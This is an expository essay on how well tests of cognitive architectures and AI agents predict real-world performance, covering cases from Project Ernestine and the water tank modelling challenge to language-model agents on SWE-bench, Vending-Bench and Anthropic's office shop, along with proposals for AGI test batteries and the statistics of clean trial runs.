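Even if a test proved that Soar or ACT-R was responsible for a result, the result might not hold outside the test. Kotseruba and Tsotsos doubted that laboratory replications reveal much about wider ability, but few projects have measured the difference between performance in tests and in use. Measuring it requires making a prediction in advance and checking it in ordinary use. A telephone company provided one of the best examples.

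### Project Ernestine

New England Telephone was considering new workstations for its toll and assistance operators, who answered when callers dialled 0, put through collect and calling-card calls, and recorded who should pay. Its parent company, NYNEX, estimated that cutting one second from the average call would save about $3 million a year.

The new workstation looked better because it had a graphical screen, grouped the most-used keys close together and needed fewer keystrokes for most calls. In *Project Ernestine*, Gray, John and Atwood (1993) estimated the benefit by allowing 0.28 seconds for each keystroke saved and 0.88 seconds for the faster screen, then weighting each type of call by its frequency. By that estimate, the new workstation would cut 4.1 seconds from the average call and save $12.2 million a year.

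They also built much more detailed models with a method called CPM-GOMS. GOMS stands for goals, operators, methods and selection rules, and Newell developed it with Stuart Card and Thomas Moran to analyse skilled work. In a CPM-GOMS model, an analyst lays out the steps of the task, whereas a cognitive architecture is a program that has to decide what to do next. Both draw on the same kind of research into how long people take to recognise a word, make a simple decision or press a key.

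"CPM" refers to the critical path method, which project managers use to schedule work. When activities overlap, the longest chain of dependent steps determines how long the job takes. Suppose a customer takes four seconds to read out a card number, and the operator needs one second of typing during that time. Typing twice as fast saves no time, because the operator still has to wait for the customer.

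Gray and his colleagues wrote one script for each of 15 types of call and videotaped experienced operators handling them on the existing workstation. They took the times for speech, pauses and keystrokes from the tapes, and the times for mental steps from published research. For the new workstation, which they never observed in use, they kept the same customers and typing speeds and changed only what would differ according to the manufacturer's specifications, such as the position of the keys and the speed of the system.

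Meanwhile, NYNEX ran its own trial in a working telephone office. It replaced 12 old workstations with new ones, which 24 experienced operators used for real calls over four months. The company matched each of them with a colleague who worked similar hours at a similar speed on the old equipment. The modellers worked without knowing the trial's results.

| Source of the estimate | Effect of the new workstation on an average call |
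|---|---|
| Manufacturer | 2 seconds faster |
| Keystrokes and screen speed | 4.1 seconds faster (18.6%) |
| CPM-GOMS models | 0.63 seconds slower |
| Field trial, after the first month | 0.65 seconds slower (3.4%) |

The extra time would have cost NYNEX almost $2 million a year.

*The Precis of Project Ernestine* (Gray, John and Atwood, 1992) also uses the models to explain the result, working through one calling-card call in detail. The new design removed two keystrokes from the beginning of the call, but this saved no time because the operator would have made them while greeting the customer and listening. One of the keystrokes reappeared at the end of the call, when the operator had nothing else to do at the same time, so its full duration was added to the call.

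The new keyboard had a similar problem. It put the key for ending a call next to the number pad, which encouraged operators to use their right hand for everything. On the old keyboard, the key was on the far left, so they could move their left hand towards it while still typing with the right. The new screen filled up faster, but the old one displayed its first line sooner, and operators needed only that line to start talking.

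### Why the prediction held

The operators had done the job for at least two years and handled hundreds of calls a day. They recognised each kind of call and followed a practised routine, which is the behaviour GOMS describes best. They made few mistakes, partly because the workstation would not release a call until it had all the necessary information. The task was bounded because there were only a few types of call.

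It also helped that the company wanted to know the difference between two machines. Each set of models underestimated call length by a little over 4%, so the errors nearly cancelled out in the comparison.

The match between 0.63 and 0.65 seconds is a little less remarkable than it looks. The models' estimates were more than 20% off for eight of the 15 types of call, and one was 63% off. Some were too high and others too low, so the errors largely cancelled out in the average. The trial's figure also depends on how it is calculated. If every type of call counts equally, the new workstation was 1.05 seconds slower, and including the first month, when operators were still getting used to it, raises the figure to 1.3 seconds.

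Gray and his colleagues had good reasons for their choices, since the company's costs depend on how common each type of call is and the models describe experts, not beginners. Still, the agreement to within 0.02 seconds was probably partly luck. I find it more impressive that they predicted that the workstation would be slower when nearly everyone expected it to be faster, and that they got the direction right for 12 of the 15 types of call.

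Project Ernestine is good evidence that laboratory knowledge about people can predict how they will perform at work. It therefore supports using models in place of people, for example to test a cockpit design on a simulated crew. It is much weaker evidence about agents that do the work themselves, because the operators, not the models, had to understand callers with strong accents and decide how to handle unusual requests.

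### Fitting known data and predicting new data

People are harder to predict when they are still learning or face conditions the modeller has not seen. The US Air Force had a practical interest in this problem because the simulated people in military exercises were mostly crude, so its research laboratory sponsored the Agent-based Modeling and Behavior Representation (AMBR) project. In AMBR, several teams modelled the same task with different architectures.

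*Modeling Human Behavior With Integrated Cognitive Architectures* (Gluck and Pew, 2005) describes a project that compared models of human behavior. BBN Technologies, a research company, designed the tasks and collected data from people doing them. Each team then tried to reproduce the human results, and a panel of experts met with the teams to compare the models.

The first task was a simplified version of air traffic control, in which a controller handles several aircraft at once. Four teams took part, using ACT-R, COGNET/iGEN, D-COG, and a combination of Soar with EPIC, an architecture that models the eyes and hands. Gluck and Young (2001) report in *The AMBR Model Comparison Project* that all four models approximated the trends and averages in the human data.

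This is a weak test of prediction because the teams had the human data while they were building their models and could adjust them until they fit. Models built on four quite different architectures all fit the data. This shows that each architecture could handle the task, but it gives little reason to prefer one over another or to trust any of them on a different task.

The organisers made the next modelling task harder. Controllers also had to decide whether to let an aircraft change altitude, and had to learn the right answers from feedback. The answers depended on the aircraft's size, its remaining fuel and the turbulence. In the easiest version only one of the three mattered, another version had one rule with exceptions, and the hardest had no rule. The organisers combined these versions with three levels of workload, which gave nine conditions with ten people in each.

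The modellers received the data on how people learned as soon as BBN had collected them, so Gluck and Pew, in *The AMBR Model Comparison Project*, expected the models to fit these data fairly well. They therefore added a transfer test at the end and did not give the modellers the human results for it in advance. This separated a model's ability to reproduce a set of results from its ability to predict the next set, which are often confused in published fits.

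For its entry, the Soar team kept its air traffic control model almost unchanged from the earlier round and added an existing Soar model of how people learn categories. This is a small example of the reuse of whole components that supporters of architectures hope for, although both parts came from closely related laboratory work.

### The water tank challenge

Christian Lebiere, one of the main developers of ACT-R, had experience with AMBR and similar competitions and thought many were too easy to game. If a competition includes only conditions for which entrants already have the human data, they can tune their models to those data. Lebiere, Gonzalez and colleagues argue in *Increasing Generalization Requirements for Cognitive Models* that this rewards architectures with many adjustable settings over those based on firm principles. In some other competitions, the task took so much work to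 model that the results mainly reflected the modellers' diligence.

For their own competition, the organisers chose a very simple task called Dynamic Stocks and Flows. A person sees a tank of water on a screen and tries to keep the water at a target level. In each of 100 turns, the person decides how much water to add or remove. The difficulty is that water also flows in from outside, and the person has to decide before finding out how much.

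The entrants received human data for four conditions, in which the inflow rose or fell steadily over the 100 turns, in a straight line or along a curve. The organisers then tested the models on five undisclosed conditions. In three of them, the inflow followed a repeating pattern (1, 5; the same pattern with random noise; or 0, 4, 2, 6). In the other two, the inflow rose steadily as before, but the person's decisions took effect two or three turns late. In the laboratory, 120 people did these versions.

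The new conditions might be difficult for a model that relies on a simple strategy, even if it did well in the known ones. For example, a model could always expect the next inflow to equal the last one. In one known condition, the inflow rose by 0.08 gallons a turn, so this model's tank would never be more than 0.08 gallons above the target. The instructions allowed an error of 0.1, so the model would do almost perfectly in that condition.

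Suppose the inflow alternates between 1 and 5 gallons, the target is 6, and the tank starts a turn at 6. The last inflow was 1, so the model removes 1 gallon, but 5 flow in and the level rises to 10. The model then removes 9 gallons, 4 to correct the level and 5 to offset the predicted inflow. Only 1 gallon flows in, so the level falls to 2. It keeps swinging between 10 and 2 for the rest of the game. The steadily rising condition would not have revealed this problem.

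Delays cause a different problem. If a correction takes three turns to arrive, a model that keeps reacting to the current level will repeat the same correction several times. The tank then overshoots, the model makes a larger correction in the opposite direction, and the swings grow.

*Cognitive Architectures, Model Comparison and AGI* (Lebiere, Gonzalez and Warwick, 2010) describes a model comparison that nine teams entered. The models generally did better on the repeating patterns than on the delays. With the longest delay, one of the top three models was at times 40 million gallons away from the target. A couple of the human participants had errors that extreme, but most people's errors stayed below 2,000 gallons.

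The sixth-placed entry came closest of all nine to the human results on the 1, 5, 1, 5 pattern, with a typical error of about 2.4 gallons. When the organisers added a little noise to the same pattern, it came last, with a typical error of nearly a billion gallons. Someone who had seen only the first result would probably have picked it as the best model.

*Modelling dynamic decision making with the ACT-R cognitive architecture* (Peebles and Banks, 2010) describes an entry that predicted the next water level, adjusted the outflow to bring the level back to the target, and then corrected its estimate of the inflow if it had guessed wrong. The model matched human performance reasonably well in the four known conditions but not in the five new ones. Peebles and Banks concluded that people must rely on quite different principles in conditions that look alike. They may be right, but another possibility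 is that their model captured only what people do when the inflow changes slowly.

The official scores probably make the models look worse than they were. The organisers compared individual runs using R², which is 1 when two sets of results rise and fall together perfectly and 0 when they are unrelated. No model scored above 0.05 in any of the new conditions. But people play this game very differently, and even two players using the same strategy can have a low R² if one is a turn ahead. Lebiere and his colleagues doubted that such measures suited the task.

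They therefore looked separately at how well players corrected the current level and how well they anticipated the next inflow. Most people corrected the level well, but their ability to anticipate the inflow varied widely. The winning model corrected the level better than almost anyone but was consistently one step behind on the alternating pattern. A second model was close to the average person on both measures but played exactly the same way every time. The third was more like people in how it varied and improved with practice, but it mostly anticipated the inflow poorly. Each of the three was the best model by some reasonable standard.

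Even so, the challenge is discouraging for anyone hoping to predict performance in use from a published fit. The new conditions kept the same tank, screen and goal, and changed only the pattern of inflow or added a short delay. Real use usually changes far more. Much of the work on cognitive architectures measures success by how well a model fits data the modeller has already seen, which is weak evidence of how the model will behave in new conditions.

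### IDA and the sailors

A prototype can also pass its tests and never reach its intended users, as happened with IDA (Intelligent Distribution Agent), which Stan Franklin's group at the University of Memphis built for the US Navy. IDA's successor, LIDA (Learning IDA), aims at general intelligence.

Sailors change jobs at the end of each tour of duty. The Navy employed about 280 people, called detailers, to negotiate with them and assign the new posts. Franklin's group wanted IDA to take over the detailer's role completely. According to Franklin's *An Autonomous Software Agent for Navy Personnel Work*, IDA had to follow about sixty Navy policies, keep moving costs down and still satisfy the sailor as far as possible.

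The process usually began with an email. The aircraft technicians in IDA's test community sent only a few dozen kinds of message, so IDA did not need to understand English in general. It picked out features such as the sailor's name, pay grade and preferred location, then looked up the personnel record and searched the Navy's list of vacancies for possible jobs.

It scored each job on issues such as moving cost and the sailor's preferences, and added up the scores according to their importance:

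fitness = w₁f₁ + w₂f₂ + w₃f₃ + …

Each f is the job's score on one issue, and each w is that issue's weight. For example, suppose moving cost has a weight of 0.6 and the sailor's preference a weight of 0.4. A nearby job that scores 0.9 on cost and 0.4 on preference gets 0.70. A more distant job that scores 0.5 on cost and 0.9 on preference gets 0.66, so IDA would consider the nearby job first.

IDA then worked out when the sailor could depart, added time for leave, travel and any training, and compared the arrival date with the period when the new post needed filling. Each month outside that period counted against the job, and IDA could try again with a different departure date.

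IDA made the final choice using an idea from global workspace theory, the account of consciousness behind the project. Many small programs, called codelets, competed to broadcast information to all the others. One that gave most weight to low moving costs might propose a particular job. If no other codelet objected or proposed an alternative within a set time, a timekeeper marked the job as one to offer. Repeated proposals lost strength and the time limit shortened, so the process couldn't go back and forth forever. IDA then wrote to the sailor, who could accept the job, ask for another or ask to wait for the next list. A negotiation might take half a dozen messages.

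By 2003, IDA could do everything a Navy detailer did except write the final orders. Franklin (2003), in *IDA, a Software Agent Cognitive System*, describes it as running and tested to the satisfaction of detailers, who typically nodded and said, "Yes, that's how I do it." The article opens with an exchange between IDA and a sailor who wants a job near San Diego, which reads like a record of the system in service.

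IDA was not in service. According to Franklin's other account from the same year, human detailers played the sailors in the tests, and IDA had never corresponded with sailors who were really looking for a new post. The original plan was to adapt IDA for each community of sailors and then deploy it. But two years into the five-year project, the Navy decided it wanted a system that gave each of its more than 300,000 sailors, and each command, their own agent. IDA became the starting point for that system instead.

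By contrast, the University of Memphis' page *IDA and LIDA* says in the present tense that the Navy has an agent that automates decisions about sailors' new posts. This seems to describe what IDA was designed to do, since the page gives no start date, number of sailors or other evidence of real use.

Long-term use of IDA is very unlikely, given a Navy official's remarks in April 2026. DefenseScoop's *Navy looking to expand AI-enabled pilot for talent management* quotes Ben Kohlmann, the assistant secretary responsible for Navy personnel, as saying that "up to this point, we're manually trying to place them". Kohlmann was introducing a pilot project that emails sailors a list of ten suitable jobs, and did not mention IDA. As far as public sources can show, his remarks and Franklin's account indicate that IDA was a working prototype that did not enter routine use. The larger system based on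 it does not appear to have replaced the detailers either.

IDA's path to deployment ended because the Navy changed its plans, not because IDA failed a field test. Still, the tests it passed would have been a poor guide to its performance in use. Detailers could judge whether IDA followed the right procedure, but they were less able to show how a disappointed sailor would argue with a program or whether sailors would accept its decision.

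The new pilot is more modest, suggesting jobs but leaving the choice to people. A couple of thousand sailors have already taken part. Kohlmann said that the number deciding to stay for a second term had risen by 40%, which would be a large effect if the pilot caused it. The article does not say how the Navy chose the participants or whom it compared them with, and sailors who want to stay may be more likely to use the pilot.

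### Language-model agents on benchmarks and at work

Researchers can compare benchmarks with real work more directly for language-model agents, because the same models are often used for both. The best evidence comes from software development.

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial at METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems. Sixteen developers worked on 246 real tasks in software projects on which they had an average of five years' experience. Each task was randomly assigned to allow or forbid AI tools. The developers expected AI to make them 24% faster, and afterwards they believed it had made them about 20% faster, but they took 19% longer when they could use it.

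The models in the trial did well on programming benchmarks. But a benchmark usually gives an agent a self-contained problem and checks the answer with automatic tests, whereas these developers had to meet unwritten standards for style, documentation and design in very large projects. They also knew the code so well that the AI had less to add. The trial therefore provides little evidence about beginners or people working on unfamiliar code.

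Its finding that AI tools were unhelpful is also out of date. In *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (2026), METR reported that developers from the first trial now appeared to be about 18% faster with AI, and newly recruited developers about 4% faster. Both estimates were uncertain enough that AI may have had no effect. They are probably too low, because many developers had become unwilling to work without AI and withheld the tasks where they expected it to help most.

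METR also had people who maintain software projects review agents' solutions to tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a popular test built from real software faults (*Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main*, 2026). The maintainers would have rejected about half of the solutions that had passed the automatic tests. Some of these broke other code, and others did not meet the project's standards. The agents could not revise their work after comments, as human programmers normally can, so the rejected solutions were not necessarily useless. Still, a score based on automatic tests can be about twice the share of work that a project would accept without changes.

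Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. A task is verifiable if its answer can be checked dependably, as with a mathematical proof or a program that must pass a set of tests, and open-ended if success depends on judgement, as with a design that has to please a client. Kapoor and colleagues expect AI to keep improving quickly but argue that its effects will depend more on how fast people and organisations change.

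This distinction fits the SWE-bench result well, since passing the tests is verifiable but writing code a maintainer wants is only partly so. It also suggests one reason benchmarks can mislead. Test designers need answers they can mark, so they tend to choose verifiable tasks, and developers can train models on similar tasks. Scores may then rise faster than performance on the rest of a job.

Freelance work is a harder test because most of it has to please a client. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tests agents on 240 projects that freelancers had already completed for pay, in fields such as architecture, video, game development and data analysis. Half had taken the freelancer more than 11 hours. Agents received the same instructions and files, and human judges compared their work with the freelancer's. The best agent produced acceptable work on only 2.5% of the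 projects. Many failures were basic, such as damaged files, missing parts or poor quality.

These scores describe agents from the autumn of 2025, several generations of models ago, so they don't measure what agents can do now. They are more useful as a comparison with other tests from the same period, when leading models were already solving most of the problems on SWE-bench Verified. Although the projects were real, there was no client to answer an agent's questions or ask for changes, which may have made the agents look worse than they would in ordinary use.

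In one case, researchers tested language models on nearly the same job in a simulation and then in a real shop. In *Vending-Bench*, Backlund and Petersson (2025) had models run a simulated vending machine business with $500 to start. The models ordered stock, set prices and paid a daily fee. Claude 3.5 Sonnet finished with an average of about $2,200, compared with $844 for a person on the same task. Its runs varied widely, though, and some ended badly after the model misread a situation, such as a late delivery.

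Anthropic and Andon Labs, the company behind the benchmark, then let a slightly newer model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes how the shop lost money. The model gave discounts to almost anyone who asked and sold metal cubes for less than it had paid for them. For a time it told customers to pay into an account that did not exist. It also did not accept an offer of $100 for a pack of soft drinks that cost about $15.

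The simulation left out the hardest part of the job, which was dealing with customers who ask for discounts or make up stories. It used equations to calculate how much customers would buy at a given price. The real customers were Anthropic employees, who enjoyed testing the shopkeeper and were probably more troublesome than most. The benchmark's second version adds suppliers who try to overcharge, which brings the test closer to the real shop.

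The shop also improved in a second phase at the end of 2025, when it largely stopped losing money with newer models and better tools. Part of the improvement came from simple procedures, such as checking costs and delivery times before quoting a price, although employees could still talk the agent into bad ideas. The shop doesn't fit neatly into either of the categories that Kapoor and his colleagues distinguish, because its profit is easy to check at the end of the month, but the agent has to decide whether to believe a customer long before then.

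## What evidence would show broader competence?

Even for a single job, running a shop, simulation was a poor guide to performance in the real shop. Broad competence is harder to test because it includes jobs nobody has tried the system on. Testers can only sample some tasks and infer how the system would do on the rest.

Goertzel long held that tests of broader competence mislead while a system is unfinished. Other researchers have been proposing such tests since 1980 but have run few of them. Kotseruba and Tsotsos found that no system in their survey came close to covering even the abilities they chose to review, which are a small fraction of the nearly 3,000 in one catalogue of human abilities.

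### Checklists and decathlons

Newell made an early attempt to set out what broad competence requires. In 1980, and again in 1990, he listed 13 things a theory of the mind has to explain, such as how people respond in real time, use language, draw on vast knowledge and cope with the unexpected. His lists included no tasks or pass marks. He graded Soar against them himself, and Laird later did the same.

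In 2003 two of ACT-R's developers cut the list to 12 criteria and suggested a measure for each. For language they proposed an ordinary reading test with questions about a passage. They then graded ACT-R and the classical neural network models of the 1980s and 1990s by judgement, without applying these measures. ACT-R did best on working in real time and worst on explaining how the mind evolved. Both theories received the same mix of grades (one "best", four "better", two "mixed", four "worse" and one "worst"), so the exercise is more useful for finding each theory's weak spots than for choosing between them.

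The idea of a "Cognitive Decathlon" came out of the debate over Newell's book. In 1992 a commentator suggested that architectures should compete like decathletes, who have to beat other all-rounders but not the specialists in each event. DARPA later funded a detailed design. *Is the Turing Test Still Relevant?* (Mueller, 2008) describes about 20 tasks in six groups: vision, search and navigation, manual skills, learning facts, learning words, and simple movements. Mueller's team aimed the test at the abilities of a two-year-old.

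One of the tasks is a version of the travelling salesman problem in which the agent has to visit several lights in a room by an efficient route. Checking every possible route soon takes too long as the number of lights grows. People usually find a route only about 5% longer than the best one, and the time they need grows in proportion to the number of lights. Mueller wanted to know whether an agent could do the task and, at a later stage, whether its performance followed the same pattern as people's. An agent could meet the first standard and fail the second, which would matter a great deal for modelling the mind but very little for practical use.

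Mueller's team wanted a single flexible system that acquired its skills by learning, so they paired the decathlon's small tasks with larger scenarios that would be hard to handle with a collection of special-purpose programs. DARPA funded only the design phase of the programme, so no agent had taken the decathlon when Mueller wrote. *A Partial Implementation of the BICA Cognitive Decathlon* later turned some of the tasks into software for psychology experiments that people and AI agents could use. In *Refining the Cognitive Decathlon*, Simpson and Twardy compared the tasks with a standard model of human intelligence and suggested tests to fill the gaps.

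### Coffee in a stranger's kitchen

The 2012 roadmap by Adams and colleagues starts from a much more ambitious goal, taken from the AI pioneer Nils Nilsson, that a human-level system should be able to learn most of the jobs people do for pay. Its intermediate milestones include learning unfamiliar video games, attending preschool as a robot or virtual child, working through the school reading curriculum, and joining a real high school class as an avatar on a screen.

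One milestone is the coffee test, which comes from a remark by Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak. A robot has to knock at the door of an ordinary home, explain itself, find the kitchen, work out where everything is, make coffee the way the householder likes it and serve it in another room. It may ask questions, but nobody may physically help it. The householder has agreed to the test but has no other connection with the robot's builders, so the builders don't control the kitchen.

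Adams and colleagues worried that a team could pass any fixed list of tasks with a "big switch statement", which picks a separate program written for each task. They suggested drawing the test setting from a broad class, such as any preschool instead of one the builders have seen, and including tasks that the system has to learn on the spot. They also required that the system take on new tasks without being reprogrammed by its builders, though it may change its own structure, even drastically.

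These are good rules, and people can use them without accepting the particular milestones. But Adams and colleagues left the exact tasks and scoring for later, so nobody can run the roadmap as a test yet. Gruetzemacher (2019), in *Alternative Techniques for Mapping Paths to HLAI* (human-level AI), says the workshop behind the roadmap fell short of its organisers' hopes because it produced only a series of milestones.

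*I-athlon* (Adams, Banavar and Campbell, 2016) describes 21 candidate events, from translation to common-sense physics, in which a computer both sets and marks the questions. In the video event, for example, a program shuffles the frames of a clip and scores the entrant on the share it puts back in the right place. Anyone with the same random seed can recreate the same test. Levels one to four are based on how a large group of people did, and level five is for performance far above theirs.

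Automatic marking avoids biased judges and makes new questions easy to produce. It also limits the I-athlon's events to verifiable tasks, where benchmark scores can mislead. Adams, Banavar and Campbell presented the I-athlon as a proposal and an invitation to collaborate, and reported no results.

### Giving AI systems tests made for people

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) is the most developed proposal that comes with scores. It defines AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, and bases its tests on Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, the model of intelligence that Simpson and Twardy had used to check the decathlon. Psychologists developed the theory from a century of test results, and classified human abilities by looking at which ones tend to go together.

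The map gives ten domains, each worth ten points.

| Domain | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing new long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Vision | 0 | 4 |
| Hearing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
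| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

GPT-5 is several generations old now, so the totals are out of date. The zeros are still useful because they show that neither model could learn something one day and recall it the next. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that users can easily overlook this because a model that rereads a very long record seems to remember. They call such workarounds "capability contortions".

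The framework specifies types of tasks and lets graders choose the questions. This makes it hard for developers to train on the test, but it also makes scores less precise, since two graders may reach different totals for the same model.

Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, objects to the equal weights. A slow system can still learn, but one that retains nothing can't build on experience, so it seems wrong to penalize the two failures equally. Reynolds offers illustrative weights based partly on how closely each ability correlates with general intelligence in people, with reasoning at 14% and speed at 6%.

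But those weights also cut memory storage from 10% to 7%. Applying them to the table raises GPT-5 from 57 to about 64, when the objection implies that its score should fall. Any weighted sum has this problem if one ability is essential, because strength elsewhere can make up for its absence. The better remedy is to require a minimum score in every domain, or to report the full profile without a total. Hendrycks and colleagues recommend reporting the profile, and note that a system could score 90% and still be badly impaired by amnesia.

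Reynolds's other complaint is stronger. Suppose a model scores 70% on reasoning, and 30% on similar problems a day later in a new session. A single sitting would record the 70%. Reynolds therefore proposes repeating the battery after delays and under altered conditions, and separately teaching the system something and checking whether it survives into later sessions. One of the proposed measures compares the shape of a system's profile before and after the change:

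stability = (1 + r) / 2

Here r is the correlation between the two sets of domain scores. r alone is not enough, because it would still be 1 if every score fell by half.

In March 2026, a group at Google DeepMind published a stricter protocol in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026). It divides cognition into ten faculties. Eight are basic, such as attention, learning and metacognition (monitoring one's own thinking), and the other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine them. The protocol calls for private questions that no system has seen, an independent party to audit both the tests and the results, and a comparison group that is a representative sample of adults with at least a secondary education. These people take the same tests as the systems, with the same instructions and tools. Each system then gets a profile showing where it falls among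 them.

The choice of threshold matters a lot. Burnell and colleagues say that a system below the human median on any of ten faculties shows significant weaknesses. By that standard, most adults have significant weaknesses too. If the faculties were unrelated, only one person in 1,024 would be above the median on all ten. The true share is larger because people who are good at one thing tend to be good at others, but it can't exceed half.

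The protocol is still a plan. Burnell and colleagues present profiles only of hypothetical systems, and say good tests are missing for attention, learning, metacognition and social cognition. These are close to the abilities that cognitive architectures were meant to provide.

### Physical work and paid work

One objection to both recent batteries is that a system could pass them and still be unable to wire a plug or hold down a job. Hendrycks and colleagues leave out motor skill because they want to measure the mind, not the quality of its arms and sensors. They leave out economic value because a narrow product can earn billions without being intelligent, as the iPhone has. They use a separate term, "Replacement AI", for systems that do almost every task, including physical ones, better and more cheaply than people.

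This definition is reasonable, but it suits cognitive architectures less well, because a test battery that supplies tidy inputs would hide their weakness in perception. Some older proposals handled this better. Mueller's decathlon included handling objects with two hands, and *Scientific American* describes a proposed "Construction Challenge" that would test perception and physical action together. Burnell and colleagues include controlling a body or robot among the outputs a system may have to produce.

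Burnell and colleagues accept most of the objection about economic use. They write that a cognitive test can't replace an end-to-end trial of a system in the work it will do. They argue for using both because a trial reveals that a system fails, while the cognitive profile may help explain why. They also admit that nobody has yet shown how a weakness in a given faculty affects real work.

*Improving AGI Evaluation* (Hawkins, 2025) proposes testing systems directly on the work, using methods that data scientists use to check whether a model is safe to deploy. One method is to train a system only on material from before a certain date, then ask it for work equivalent to something people produced afterwards. Hawkins's example is the paper that introduced Bitcoin, which needed no laboratory. Another is to withhold a subject in one language and see whether the system can write the missing textbook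 from what it knows in other languages. A third is a simulated office job whose rules occasionally conflict, in which case the right response is to ask for more information or pass the case to a manager.

The office job is probably the best of these, since knowing when to stop is part of nearly every job and is easy to score. Almost no human expert would have written the Bitcoin paper, so a system's failure to write it is little evidence about whether the system is general. Hawkins's jobs are also entirely digital, so they don't test physical tasks such as wiring a plug.

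### The closest demonstrations so far

Three existing results come closer to breadth than the usual single-task demonstration, and each supplies something the others lack.

Spaun is a simulated brain of about 2.5 million neurons that Chris Eliasmith's group at the University of Waterloo published in 2012. It receives images of digits and symbols and answers by drawing with a simulated arm. A code at the start of each run selects one of eight tasks, and nobody alters the model between tasks. Spaun can copy a digit, recognise it, count, recall a list, answer questions about a list, learn which of three gambles gives the most reward, infer a rule from examples, and complete patterns like those in an intelligence test.

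Spaun uses the same simulated vision, working memory and arm for all eight of its tasks, so it is more than a program that switches between eight separate modules. But its builders chose the tasks and worked out most of the connections in advance, and the 2012 model can't learn a ninth task. It sees only neat characters on a blank background. Spaun is good evidence that one fixed system can share its parts among several laboratory tasks, but it doesn't show whether such a system could take on a task its builders hadn't planned.

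Rosie, the Soar agent that learns from instructions, addresses that gap. People have taught it more than 60 games and puzzles. The teacher explains the legal moves and the goal in restricted English, and Rosie turns the explanation into knowledge it can use to look for a solution, so adding a game doesn't require a programmer.

However, the games all have a small number of pieces, definite moves and an easily recognised goal, and a teacher who knows which sentences Rosie understands has an advantage. The instruction is also a form of human preparation, so a fair account would count the teacher's words and minutes for each game. If the sixtieth game needed much less explanation than a similar early one, Rosie would be building on what it had learned. Learning sixty games still doesn't show whether the same method would work for a task without clear rules, such as calming an angry customer.

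Soar agents have also run for 30 days without a break. Most demonstrations last minutes, so this is useful evidence that the software doesn't slow to a halt or crash as its memories fill up. It is weak evidence of broader competence, however, because an agent can run for a month while doing the same thing every day or doing it badly. Even 30 days without a serious mistake wouldn't rule out an average of one every ten days, since an agent with that error rate would still have about a 5% chance of making none in a month.

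No published demonstration seems to combine all three, with one fixed system that learns new tasks from outsiders and keeps doing them for weeks.

### Designing a test that would convince an outsider

If a company says that its agent, built on a cognitive architecture, can do almost any clerical job, past cases where evidence in this field fell short suggest how to check the claim.

The company first hands over a finished copy, and after that its staff may not edit the code, the rules or the standing instructions. The agent may keep learning, as the 2012 roadmap allows. If the agent relies on a language model, the model version has to stay the same throughout, because otherwise an improvement could come from the model's developer rather than from the agent's learning.

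Outsiders then choose the tasks, because builders tend to choose ones that suit their system, often without noticing. The company states in advance what counts as a clerical job, so that it can't later dismiss a task as unfair, and the testers draw jobs at random from that range. Sixty employers might each write one task after the company hands over a copy of the system.

Evaluators also need to log the human help a system receives, including interviews with the employer, example files, corrections and rescues. Otherwise, a system that needs 100 hours of preparation for each job looks the same as one that needs ten minutes.

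The agent should be compared with a simpler system, such as the same language model with short instructions and the same tools, or a few narrow programs and a switch that picks one for each task. If the simpler system does as well, the test gives no evidence that the architecture helps. People should also attempt the tasks with the same materials, to find the ones that are badly described or impossible.

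These comparisons need many tasks. If the agent completes 48 of 60 tasks and the simpler system completes 42 of a different 60, the gap between 80% and 70% could easily be luck. To reliably detect a true ten-point difference, the testers would need roughly 300 tasks for each system, or fewer if both attempt the same ones.

The trial also has to run for weeks. An agent that makes a ruinous mistake once in 200 hours of work will almost always get through a one-hour demonstration, but over a month of continuous work it would make three or four such mistakes on average. A long trial could also use Reynolds's delayed retests to check whether the agent still follows an instruction from the first day.

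### What a clean record proves

Suppose the agent makes no mistakes at all. If its true failure rate is p and the runs are independent, the chance of n clean runs in a row is:

(1 − p)ⁿ

An agent that fails 5% of the time has a 0.95⁶⁰, or about 4.6%, chance of completing 60 runs with no failures. With 95% confidence, 60 clean runs therefore rule out failure rates above about 4.9%, but not lower ones. Dividing three by the number of clean runs approximates this limit, giving 5% for 60 runs and 0.5% for 600.

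Whether a 5% error rate is acceptable depends on the job. It may be fine for an agent that suggests restaurants, but an agent that handles 1,000 insurance claims a day would get 50 of them wrong.

The calculation also assumes that the runs are independent, and often they aren't. Suppose a coffee-making robot does ten runs in each of six kitchens, and whether it succeeds depends almost entirely on the kitchen. The testers then have closer to six independent results than 60, and six successes with no failures are compatible with failure in up to 39% of kitchens. Running the same prompt 60 times has the same weakness.

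Breadth is harder to establish than reliability. Imagine 600 clean runs, 200 each of booking travel, answering email and filing invoices. The agent is clearly good at those three jobs, with a likely failure rate below 1.5% in each. For a fourth kind of job, such as settling a dispute between two colleagues, the number that matters is three, because the testers have tried only three kinds of work. Even if they had picked the three at random, the formula gives:

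(1 − q)³ = 0.05, so q ≈ 0.63

Here q is the share of all kinds of job that the agent can't do. After three successes out of three, it could still fail at 63% of the others. The remaining 597 runs hardly change this.

Getting q down to 5% takes about 60 kinds of job, again drawn at random. Running 60 kinds of job ten times each therefore supports a claim about breadth better than running three kinds 200 times each, even though each kind gets a rougher score.

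Rosie's record covers about 60 games. If outsiders had drawn 60 games at random from a large collection and Rosie had learned them all, they could conclude with 95% confidence that it can learn at least 95% of the collection. But the actual games weren't drawn at random, and even a random sample would not support conclusions about jobs outside the collection.

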